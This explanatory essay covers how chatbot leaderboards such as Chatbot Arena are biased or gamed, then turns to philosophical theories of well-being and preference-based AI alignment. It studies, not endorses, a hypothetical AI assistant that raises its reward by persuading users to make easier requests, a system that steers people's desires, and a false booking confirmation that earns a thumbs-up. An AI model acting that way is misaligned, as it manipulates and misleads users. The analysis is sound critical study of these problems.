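The models at the top of the leaderboard have similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 56 rating points, or about three points per place.

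Chance error is often larger than that. If a model's votes split roughly evenly and its opponents' ratings are well known, its rating has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes. At 1,000 votes, the 95% interval is about ±22 points. At 10,000 it is about ±7 points, which is still more than two places on the leaderboard in either direction.

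### Length and style

Longer answers tend to win comparisons, whether people or AI models judge them. In AlpacaEval, an automatic test, a language model compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, and developers could raise their win rate by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) was an early attempt to correct for this. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then estimates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal.

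*RainbowPO* (2024) reports that correcting for length raised the test's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.93 to 0.98. The Arena ranking didn't yet adjust for length, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge had favoured long answers more than human voters did. It doesn't show that the new score was free of length bias. The correction was also incomplete, since *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the answer length it asked for.

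Chatbot Arena added its own adjustment in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, put style into the Bradley–Terry formula next to the models:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_s\gamma_s z_s\Big)$$

Here β is a model's strength, *z_s* is the difference between the two answers on style feature *s*, and γ_s is the effect of that feature, which the regression estimates from all the votes. The features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, the difference is divided by the total:

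$$z_{\text{length}}=\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

Suppose model A always writes 600 tokens and model B 300, so *z* is 1/3, and suppose γ for length is 0.6. If A wins 55% of their contests, the total gap is 0.20, or 35 rating points. Length accounts for all of it (0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20), so the adjusted ratings are equal.

On the real votes, length had by far the largest effect of the style features. After the ratings were adjusted for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues warn that the adjustment relies on observed votes, not an experiment. An explanation that works through a problem step by step is both longer and better, and the regression may count some of its quality as an effect of length. Someone choosing a chatbot may also want to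 know which answers people like, formatting included, and the unadjusted rating is a closer measure of that.

Arena now uses style control in its standard method, though not everywhere. In August 2025 it found that style had different effects in search, so it returned to unadjusted ratings on the search leaderboard while it studied those effects. In May 2026 it added corrections for two biases in votes from ordinary chats. Voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and they tended to favour models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat.

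Scores on rubric benchmarks such as HealthBench are similarly hard to interpret without knowing how long the answers were, because longer answers usually meet more criteria.

### When two votes change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched older public datasets for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. They recalculated the ratings to confirm each change.

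| Dataset | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were both upsets, in which one of the top two models, a preview version of GPT-4, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley–Terry formula gives such votes extra influence. Removing a loss raises a model's score by roughly

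$$\frac{p}{\sum p(1-p)}$$

where *p* is the predicted chance that the model would win that contest, and the sum runs over all its contests. A loss to an equal has a *p* of 0.5, while a loss to a much weaker model might have a *p* of 0.95 and count nearly twice as much.

Even so, removing two votes can't change a rating much. If the model had 5,000 contests and *p*(1 − *p*) averaged 0.2, removing both upsets would raise its rating by about a third of a point. The top two models must have been nearly tied, so the result is better evidence of how little first place meant than of the quality of the votes. Huang and colleagues also chose the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, and removing two random votes would almost never change which model came first.

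They suggest that MT-bench's rankings are more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, and rankings with wide gaps between models are harder to overturn, whoever judges them.

Deliberate manipulation is a more practical worry. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking. Arena now removes votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns and votes on prompts meant to make a model reveal its name.

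### Private tests and unequal sampling

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. Singh and colleagues combined data on 2 million contests and found that Meta tested 27 private models in the run-up to the release of Llama 4 in April 2025. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the one with the highest rating may be choosing a better model, but luck has probably also raised that model's rating.

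Among 50 equally good versions, luck will make the highest rating about 2.25 standard errors too high on average. With 3,000 votes per version, the standard error is about 6.3 points, so the winner's rating will be about 14 points too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar figure of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that the effect fades as new votes come in.

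Singh and colleagues' simulation gave a much larger gain, though they report it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the figure depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. That is a fair objection to the number, but real versions do vary. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of one of their own models, which were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. Two identical copies of a smaller model were rated 1052 and 1069, with four models in between. LMArena replies, correctly, that the intervals of the identical copies overlap. The intervals of the two different versions also overlap.

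LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is persuasive if the voters' taste is the right goal and the company releases the model it tested. The version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025), and Meta released a different version to the public.

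Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions privately. Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough votes have arrived after the release. A company that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

The other dispute is about how often each model appears. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models whose developers published only the weights received 29.7%. LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from which models each side counts as open, since Singh and colleagues' two figures add up to 38.6%.

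Extra appearances don't raise a rating by themselves, but they make it more precise. Arena also reweights votes to correct for unequal sampling. Since July 2025 it has used an improved method that gives less weight to contests that appear often. Arena states in its policy that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however it samples. But reweighting can't replace missing votes. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing. Meanwhile, the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at Russian would keep a rating based mostly on English prompts. In a simulation with four models and a shift in the kind of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

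A company whose models appear more often also collects more of the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures, containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). LMArena points out that ArenaHard is separate from the Arena and uses an AI judge. The two rankings have a correlation of 98.6%, but a model trained on such prompts might not gain as much with human voters.

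Both sides have a stake in the argument. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to model developers.

### Composite indices

A composite index combines scores from several benchmarks into one number, usually by averaging them. The choice of weights can then decide which model wins. Suppose an index includes two coding tests, one science test and one test of reading long documents, and two models have these invented scores:

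| | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Science | Documents | Average of the four tests | Average of the three subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 78 | 60 | 64 | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| Model B | 70 | 68 | 69 | 74 | 70.3 | 70.7 |

A ranks first if every test counts equally, but B ranks first if every subject counts equally, with the two coding tests sharing one weight. Both weightings are reasonable. If science and documents have equal weight, A leads whenever coding makes up more than about 46% of the index, and the scores don't determine what coding's share should be.

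If A had done better on all four tests, no weights could reverse the order, but any one of the tests would have been enough to rank the two models. Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, in *Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks*, found the same trade-off in existing benchmarks, where the more the tasks disagree about which models are better, the more the overall ranking shifts with changes that shouldn't matter.

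Some indices avoid the problem of different scales by using only the order of the models on each task. A common version is the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over tasks. This is the Borda count again, with tasks in place of voters. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, so A leads by 60% to 40%. B's developer then adds C, a slightly weaker copy of B that comes just behind it on every task. A's mean win rate stays at 60%, but B's rises to 70%.

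*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark* (2026) analyses an alternative that compares two models, A and B, by counting the tasks on which each does at least as well as the other. Adding or removing other models doesn't change the result between A and B. But majorities can form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

An index's ranking can also change when its publisher redefines one of the components. In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models that carry out tasks with software tools, using signals such as how often users download the resulting files. One signal, Bash Recovery, measured how many turns a model took to recover after a failed command. A model that failed on 2 commands in 100 and took three turns to recover each time would therefore score worse than one that failed on 20 in 100 and recovered in one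 turn.

On 12 October 2026 Arena replaced this signal with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command and would put the first model ahead. Arena reported that "many models have shifted." Two weeks earlier it had made a similar change to its Steerability signal, which had given models credit for fixing mistakes after a user corrected them but not for avoiding mistakes. The new definitions seem clearly better, but Bash Reliability also relies on an AI judge to decide which commands failed, and that judge can make the same errors as verifiers in rubric training.

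### Comparing the remedies

Reporting confidence intervals is the easiest improvement. Arena now gives each model's rank and a rank spread. The best rank a model could have is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. If neighbouring models are three points apart and all have intervals of ±22, a model in the middle of the table could be about 14 places higher or lower. The intervals account only for chance in which votes were collected, so they would be just as narrow if every voter were swayed by the length of the answers.

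Duplicate models need a different remedy. If two companies each submit one model and the models are equally good, each company comes first half the time. If one company adds a second copy of its model, it comes first about two times in three. Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose the company with two copies ranks one above the other. If the higher-ranked copy scores 1052 and the other scores 1069, both get 1052. If the scores are reversed, the higher-ranked copy keeps its 1069, which it could have earned without the second copy.

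Hays and colleagues prove that the most a company can then gain by submitting duplicates shrinks as the number of votes grows. Their proof assumes that all voters have the same underlying preferences. When voters disagree, duplicates can also change the ranking through the Borda effect, which doesn't go away with more votes.

Publishing every score separately avoids having to choose weights. Arena says that aggregated leaderboards "obscure key performance differences", and it has separate rankings for fields such as law, medicine and mathematics. A reader who needs help with contracts can ignore the coding results. But each category has fewer votes, and Arena's category for expert-level prompts contains only 5.5% of all prompts, so its intervals should be about four times as wide as those of the overall ranking. Companies can also choose to advertise only the categories their models win.

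*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) keeps a single list but requires that, for every *k*, no large enough group of users prefers a model outside the top *k* to all the models in it. If 60% of voters mainly want code and 40% want help with writing, a ranking by average strength could fill the first five places with coding models. The paper's rule should also put a good writing model near the top.

Evaluation by outcome measures whether the task succeeded instead of which answer people liked. It works best where success is easy to define, such as whether a command ran. In those cases, a longer or more flattering answer earns nothing extra. Someone still has to choose which outcomes to count, as the changes to Agent Arena's signals show. Many outcomes that a website can observe are only partial evidence of success, since a user may download a report before noticing that its figures are wrong.

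## Whether a satisfied preference is a good measure of what people value

Even if developers could record every preference and its strength exactly, and put everyone's preferences on a common scale, a higher total would be worth pursuing only if people are better off when they get what they prefer. Philosophers discuss this as part of the question of what well-being is.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted the answers into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, also called desire-satisfaction theories, it is the life that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them. Only desire theories make getting what you want the thing that matters in itself. On the others, a satisfied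 preference is at best a sign that something else has gone well. (A desire is for one thing and a preference ranks two, but the arguments here apply to both.)

A desire counts as satisfied when the thing the person wants comes about, even if they never find out. Someone who wants honest friends but has deceitful ones has an unsatisfied desire, however happy the friendships make them. A thumbs-up records how the person feels, so it is weak evidence that their desire was satisfied. For example, a user who receives a false booking confirmation may give a thumbs-up because they don't know that no booking was made.

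Some desires seem to have nothing to do with a person's own well-being. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never finds out. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, so he considers a theory that counts only desires about one's own life. Heathwood objects in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone's Life Go Best”* that this theory excludes too much. A fan's desire for their team to win isn't about the fan's own life, but the win still seems good for the fan.

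### How to count desires

To add up satisfied desires, we need a way to count them, and there is no obvious one. Someone who wants a holiday in Rome may want the food, the ruins and the sun. If we count these as three desires, each as strong as the original, the same holiday counts as doing them three times as much good. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, gives each person one net strength of desire for each feature of an outcome. This avoids counting a feature twice, but it doesn't settle how finely to divide the outcome into features.

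Desires for means create a similar problem. Suppose someone wants to catch a train only because they want to see a friend. If desires for means count too, a journey with four changes could benefit them more than a direct train, because each change would satisfy another desire. Some theorists therefore count only desires for things wanted for their own sake. *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* stays neutral on this, partly because the two kinds of desire are hard to tell apart and partly because some intuitions suggest that getting a means can benefit a person in itself.

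Heathwood writes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all desire theorists give stronger desires more weight, but agree less about whether duration matters. Suppose one desire has a strength of 2 and lasts ten years, and another has a strength of 10 and lasts one year. The short desire counts five times as much if we consider only strength, but the long one counts twice as much if we multiply strength by years.

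Even with agreed units, there are several ways to combine desires. Hemmerich sets out four. If *D_x* is the strength of a desire for *x*, *S_x* is how far it is satisfied (from 0 to 1), and we leave out aversions, a person's well-being *W* is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Totalism:}\quad & W=\sum_x D_xS_x\\
\text{Proportionalism:}\quad & W=\frac{\sum_x D_xS_x}{\sum_x D_x}\\
\text{Differentialism:}\quad & W=\sum_x D_xS_x-\sum_x D_x(1-S_x)\\
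\text{Antifrustrationism:}\quad & W=-\sum_x D_x(1-S_x)
\end{aligned}$$

Totalism adds up satisfied desires, while proportionalism uses the proportion of all desires that are satisfied. Differentialism subtracts unsatisfied desires from satisfied ones. Antifrustrationism counts only unsatisfied desires and treats them as losses.

Hemmerich tests these rules on Anna, a depressed woman who has lost every desire except to lie in bed all day, which she does. The table compares her with an active person, using invented strengths for their desires. Anna's one desire has a strength of 1. The active person's satisfied desires have a total strength of 80, and their unsatisfied desires total 20.

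| Rule | Active person | Anna | Effect of gaining a new satisfied desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 80 | 1 | Better |
| Proportionalism | 0.8 | 1 | Better, unless already at the maximum |
| Differentialism | 60 | 1 | Better |
| Antifrustrationism | −20 | 0 | None |

Proportionalism and antifrustrationism give Anna the highest possible score, because she has no unsatisfied desires. Totalism and differentialism avoid this, but they and proportionalism face another objection. Suppose Gertrude, who has just turned 80, forms a desire to live past 70, which is satisfied as soon as she has it. She then forms desires to live past 65, 60 and 55. Under every rule except antifrustrationism, each new desire can make her better off, which Hemmerich finds absurd.

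It is difficult to exclude desires that are already satisfied when they form. If Dorothy forms the desire to live past 50 one second before her fiftieth birthday, it is not yet satisfied. If she forms it a second later, it already is. Anyone defending a rule that counts the earlier desire but ignores the later one would need to explain why a difference of one second matters to her well-being.

These problems arise only when people gain or lose desires. If someone's desires stay the same, satisfying one of them makes that person better off under all four rules, other things being equal. Counting satisfied preferences is therefore safest for choices that don't change what people want, such as which train to take. It is riskier as a target for a system that can influence people's desires.

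### Adding up desires or judging a life as a whole

Parfit calls a theory summative if it adds up all of a person's desires about their life. He argues against such theories by imagining that someone makes you addicted to a drug. From then on, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can always satisfy. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life continues as before. You would prefer not to be addicted, but only fairly weakly. If the morning desire has a strength of 10 and the wish not to be addicted has a strength of 2, each day adds 10 and subtracts at most 2, so a summative theory implies that the person who made you addicted benefited you.

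Ignoring desires that people would prefer not to have doesn't solve the problem. Someone in great pain strongly wants it to stop but would prefer not to have that desire, so ignoring the desire would imply that great pain can't be bad for them.

Parfit therefore prefers a global theory, which counts only preferences about a whole life, or about a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, so the drug makes your life worse. The morning desires don't count separately, because you already considered them when you formed that preference.

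In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant (2025) argues that this global theory is indistinguishable from the view, popular among social scientists, that well-being is satisfaction with one's life. He also argues that only this kind of theory lets individuals decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. In the drug case, a summative theory counts your life as better because your cravings are satisfied, even if you judge it to be worse.

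Heathwood doubts that the global theory does better, partly because "global" is hard to define. A single injection is also a part of your life that you can consider as a whole, so the desire for it seems to count after all. The example may also be incoherent. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, so the injections must be pleasant. The drug then resembles a morning coffee that someone craves, enjoys and can always get.

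Heathwood accepts that such a drug could be good for you. He compares the wish not to be addicted with an aversion to innocent pleasures left over from a severe religious upbringing. But under a summative theory, the drug could be good for you even if the wish were well founded, because only the wish's strength counts.

Parfit's other example compares fifty wonderful years with an endless life that is barely worth living. If a wonderful year is worth 100 units and a drab one is worth 1, the drab life has the higher total after 5,000 years. Parfit would still prefer the fifty wonderful years, which are also the better life under the global theory.

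Heathwood replies with a series of lives, each twice as long as the one before and about 95% as good per year. He thinks each life is clearly preferable to the one before. After 90 steps, a year is only about 1% as good as at the start. Someone who prefers each life to the one before, but also prefers the first life to the final one, has cyclic preferences. A global theory must then either accept that the first life is both better and worse than the final one, or correct the person's preferences before using them. Greaves and Lederman list this as a standard objection to simple preference theories, since people's preferences may be cyclic but the relation of being better off cannot be.

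The global theory doesn't remove the need to count desires either. Hemmerich points out that it only restricts which desires matter, so we still need a rule for combining them when someone has several global desires. A desire to live past the age of five is about one's whole life, but any adult who forms it has already satisfied it.

A vote between two answers expresses a local preference. Collecting more votes doesn't show what someone wants overall, just as counting the handfuls of potato chips a party guest takes doesn't show whether they want the bowl refilled.

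### Preferences that are misinformed, adapted or created

Someone who wants to drink from a glass without knowing that it contains poison won't benefit from getting their wish. Most desire theorists respond by counting what people would want if they were better informed or more rational. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy, 1999) described an apparent consensus for some version of this view. Parfit quotes an early version from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which a person's good is what they would now want if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every option.

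Better information doesn't guarantee better preferences. Parfit discusses a man, imagined by John Rawls, who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass although he knows he could do important work in applied mathematics. Parfit's worse case is someone who knows the alternatives and most wants to cause others as much pain as possible without being detected. Sidgwick also required that desires be "in harmony with reason", which adds a standard of what is worth wanting. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* calls ideal desires "the deus ex machina of the desire satisfaction literature", because philosophers use them to answer whatever objection comes up. It also notes that a fully informed person could still change what they want, so idealising desires doesn't settle whether earlier or later ones should count.

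Preferences also adapt to what is available, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued. A girl whose family won't let her go to school may stop wanting to go. She then has one fewer unsatisfied desire, though she still gets no schooling. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a preference shaped by oppressive or addictive surroundings is no better informed than the one it replaced. We therefore can't decide which of the two to use just by asking which is better informed.

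Someone may also create a preference in order to satisfy it. Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a life in a new city, with new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. You would not be allowed to go back, but a drug would gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. You would end up with far more of your desires satisfied than if you refused.

Most people wouldn't consider the offer. Judging it by your present desires explains why, but the same method gives the wrong answer about an unfamiliar dish that you would love once you tried it. The method also makes the verdict depend on what you choose, because if you accepted the offer, your new desires would favour the new life.

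Heathwood concludes that the new life would be better for you, but that refusing it needn't be irrational. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that taking a similar pill could be worse for someone who prefers to honour their current attachments. On either view, a system that maximised your satisfied desires could push you into a life you would reasonably refuse.

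Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a version of this problem for AI assistants. Suppose an assistant's aim is to maximise its total reward over many instructions:

$$U=\sum_t R(s_t,c_t)$$

Here *s_t* is the situation and *c_t* the instruction in force at step *t*. If the assistant earns 0.9 for an easy request and 0.5 for a hard one, it gains 0.4 by persuading the user to ask for something easier. They suggest giving the assistant preferences only between ways of carrying out the same series of instructions. It would then have no reason to prefer easier instructions, but they acknowledge that it remains unclear how to build this at scale.

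### Whether an extra satisfied preference does any good

The philosopher Christoph Fehige argued in 1998 that creating a preference and then satisfying it does no good. On his view, antifrustrationism, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, and what matters is avoiding frustrated ones. *Against Conditional Beneficence* discusses a similar feature of promises, which is that we have reason to keep the promises we make but no reason to make more just so we can keep them.

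Antifrustrationism easily explains why taking Parfit's drug wouldn't make you better off. Satisfying the morning desires adds nothing, and the wish not to be addicted counts against taking it. Gertrude likewise gains nothing from satisfying her new desires. But the view doesn't help with the billionaire's offer, and may even imply that you should accept, because the drug on offer removes desires that your old life would have left unsatisfied.

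Hemmerich's prison example illustrates this objection. Beth is in prison and strongly wants to be free. She could try to escape through a tunnel, which has a 90% chance of working, or take a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom. Suppose the desire has a strength of 50. Under antifrustrationism, the pill scores 0 and the tunnel scores −5 on average, so the pill is the better choice. Under totalism, the pill still scores 0 but the tunnel scores 45 on average, so the tunnel is better.

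A defender of Fehige could keep counting Beth's present desire after the pill has removed it, but then people would also lose well-being when childhood ambitions they have outgrown go unfulfilled.

Antifrustrationism also gives every life with an unsatisfied desire a score below zero. A wonderful life with one small disappointment would then not be worth living, a conclusion Fehige accepts. Peter Singer once suggested treating a certain amount of frustration as the zero point, but he conceded that this seems ad hoc.

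### Reasons and incommensurable values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences are evidence of what people value, but argue that AI systems shouldn't treat them as the goal. One of their arguments is that people construct preferences from values such as honesty, health and beauty, so to predict what people would choose in new situations, a system needs to know their reasons, which votes don't record. Suppose two people prefer the same flat, which is quiet and next to a park. One sleeps badly and the other has a dog. A quiet flat far from any park would suit only the first, but their original choices don't show this.

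Scoring more features of each option helps only partly, because many values aren't features that a system can measure directly. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with the rest of its field, and judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the values against each other as far as they can, and then decide.

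Sometimes people can't complete the second stage because their values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may think that neither option is better and that the two aren't equally good.

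A well-known argument for complete preferences is that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone can't rank A against B. They own A and $10, which they prefer to A alone. They might swap both for B, and later swap B for A, ending up $10 poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Thornley and by Petersen, reply that people can prevent this loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already given up. Someone following this rule would refuse the second swap.

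If an assistant gives each country a single score, one will almost always score highest. The assistant may then steer the person towards it before they have decided. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't object to single scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how much extra cost or time they would accept.

### Norms that fit a system's role

For broader tasks, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows someone's preferences. When a choice is hard, it explains the options without pretending to know which is better. It lets people's values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help someone harm others.

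Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works partly in this way. Annotators who judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless are applying a standard, and may not be reporting what they would want as users. The difference affects how developers should combine judgements. Most users might enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether a developer should offer one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, and that judgements of harm should give priority to the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the effects.

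*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which would record values in a structured form that separates lasting values from fads and addictions and shows how values support one another. For example, a model could record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. An assistant using such a model could find out that a user who asks about health cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible.

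Edelman and colleagues also criticise written guidelines, such as the constitutions that some AI companies use, for relying on a language model to work out what the values in them mean. But they describe their own approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, so it is too early to tell whether a system built this way would serve people better than one trained on their preferences.

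### Who decides which norms apply

One advantage of preference theories is that they let people judge their own lives. If a man wants to count blades of grass and harms nobody, it isn't obvious who else is entitled to decide that his life is going badly. Hemmerich notes that some desire theorists accept that counting grass is good for him. A developer who overrides users' preferences by appealing to their deeper values needs some way to show that the users hold those values.

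Idealised preferences offer a compromise, since they start from what a person cares about and correct only their mistakes. Edelman and colleagues object that someone has to decide what counts as full information, or which conditions make a choice unreliable, and that preferences can't settle these questions. This is a good objection, but it applies to thick models too, because someone has to decide that compulsive scrolling is an addiction and friendship is a value. The main advantage of a thick model may be that it makes such judgements explicit, so people can challenge them.

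Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its norms. Where those people haven't agreed, developers could use norms they think the people would hypothetically accept. If a system has little effect on others, each party could run its own version. The researchers expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on how to rank every outcome. This seems likely for minimum standards, such as not helping with violence, but less likely for questions such as how hard an assistant should try to dissuade an adult from a risky plan.

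Developers can find out which norms people accept only by asking them or by predicting their answers. Those answers are also preferences, about norms, and combining them still requires a voting rule or a bargaining procedure. Giving more weight to the people most affected doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to decide who they are. Patients, relatives and doctors could all claim to be the most affected by how bluntly a chatbot discusses a terminal diagnosis.
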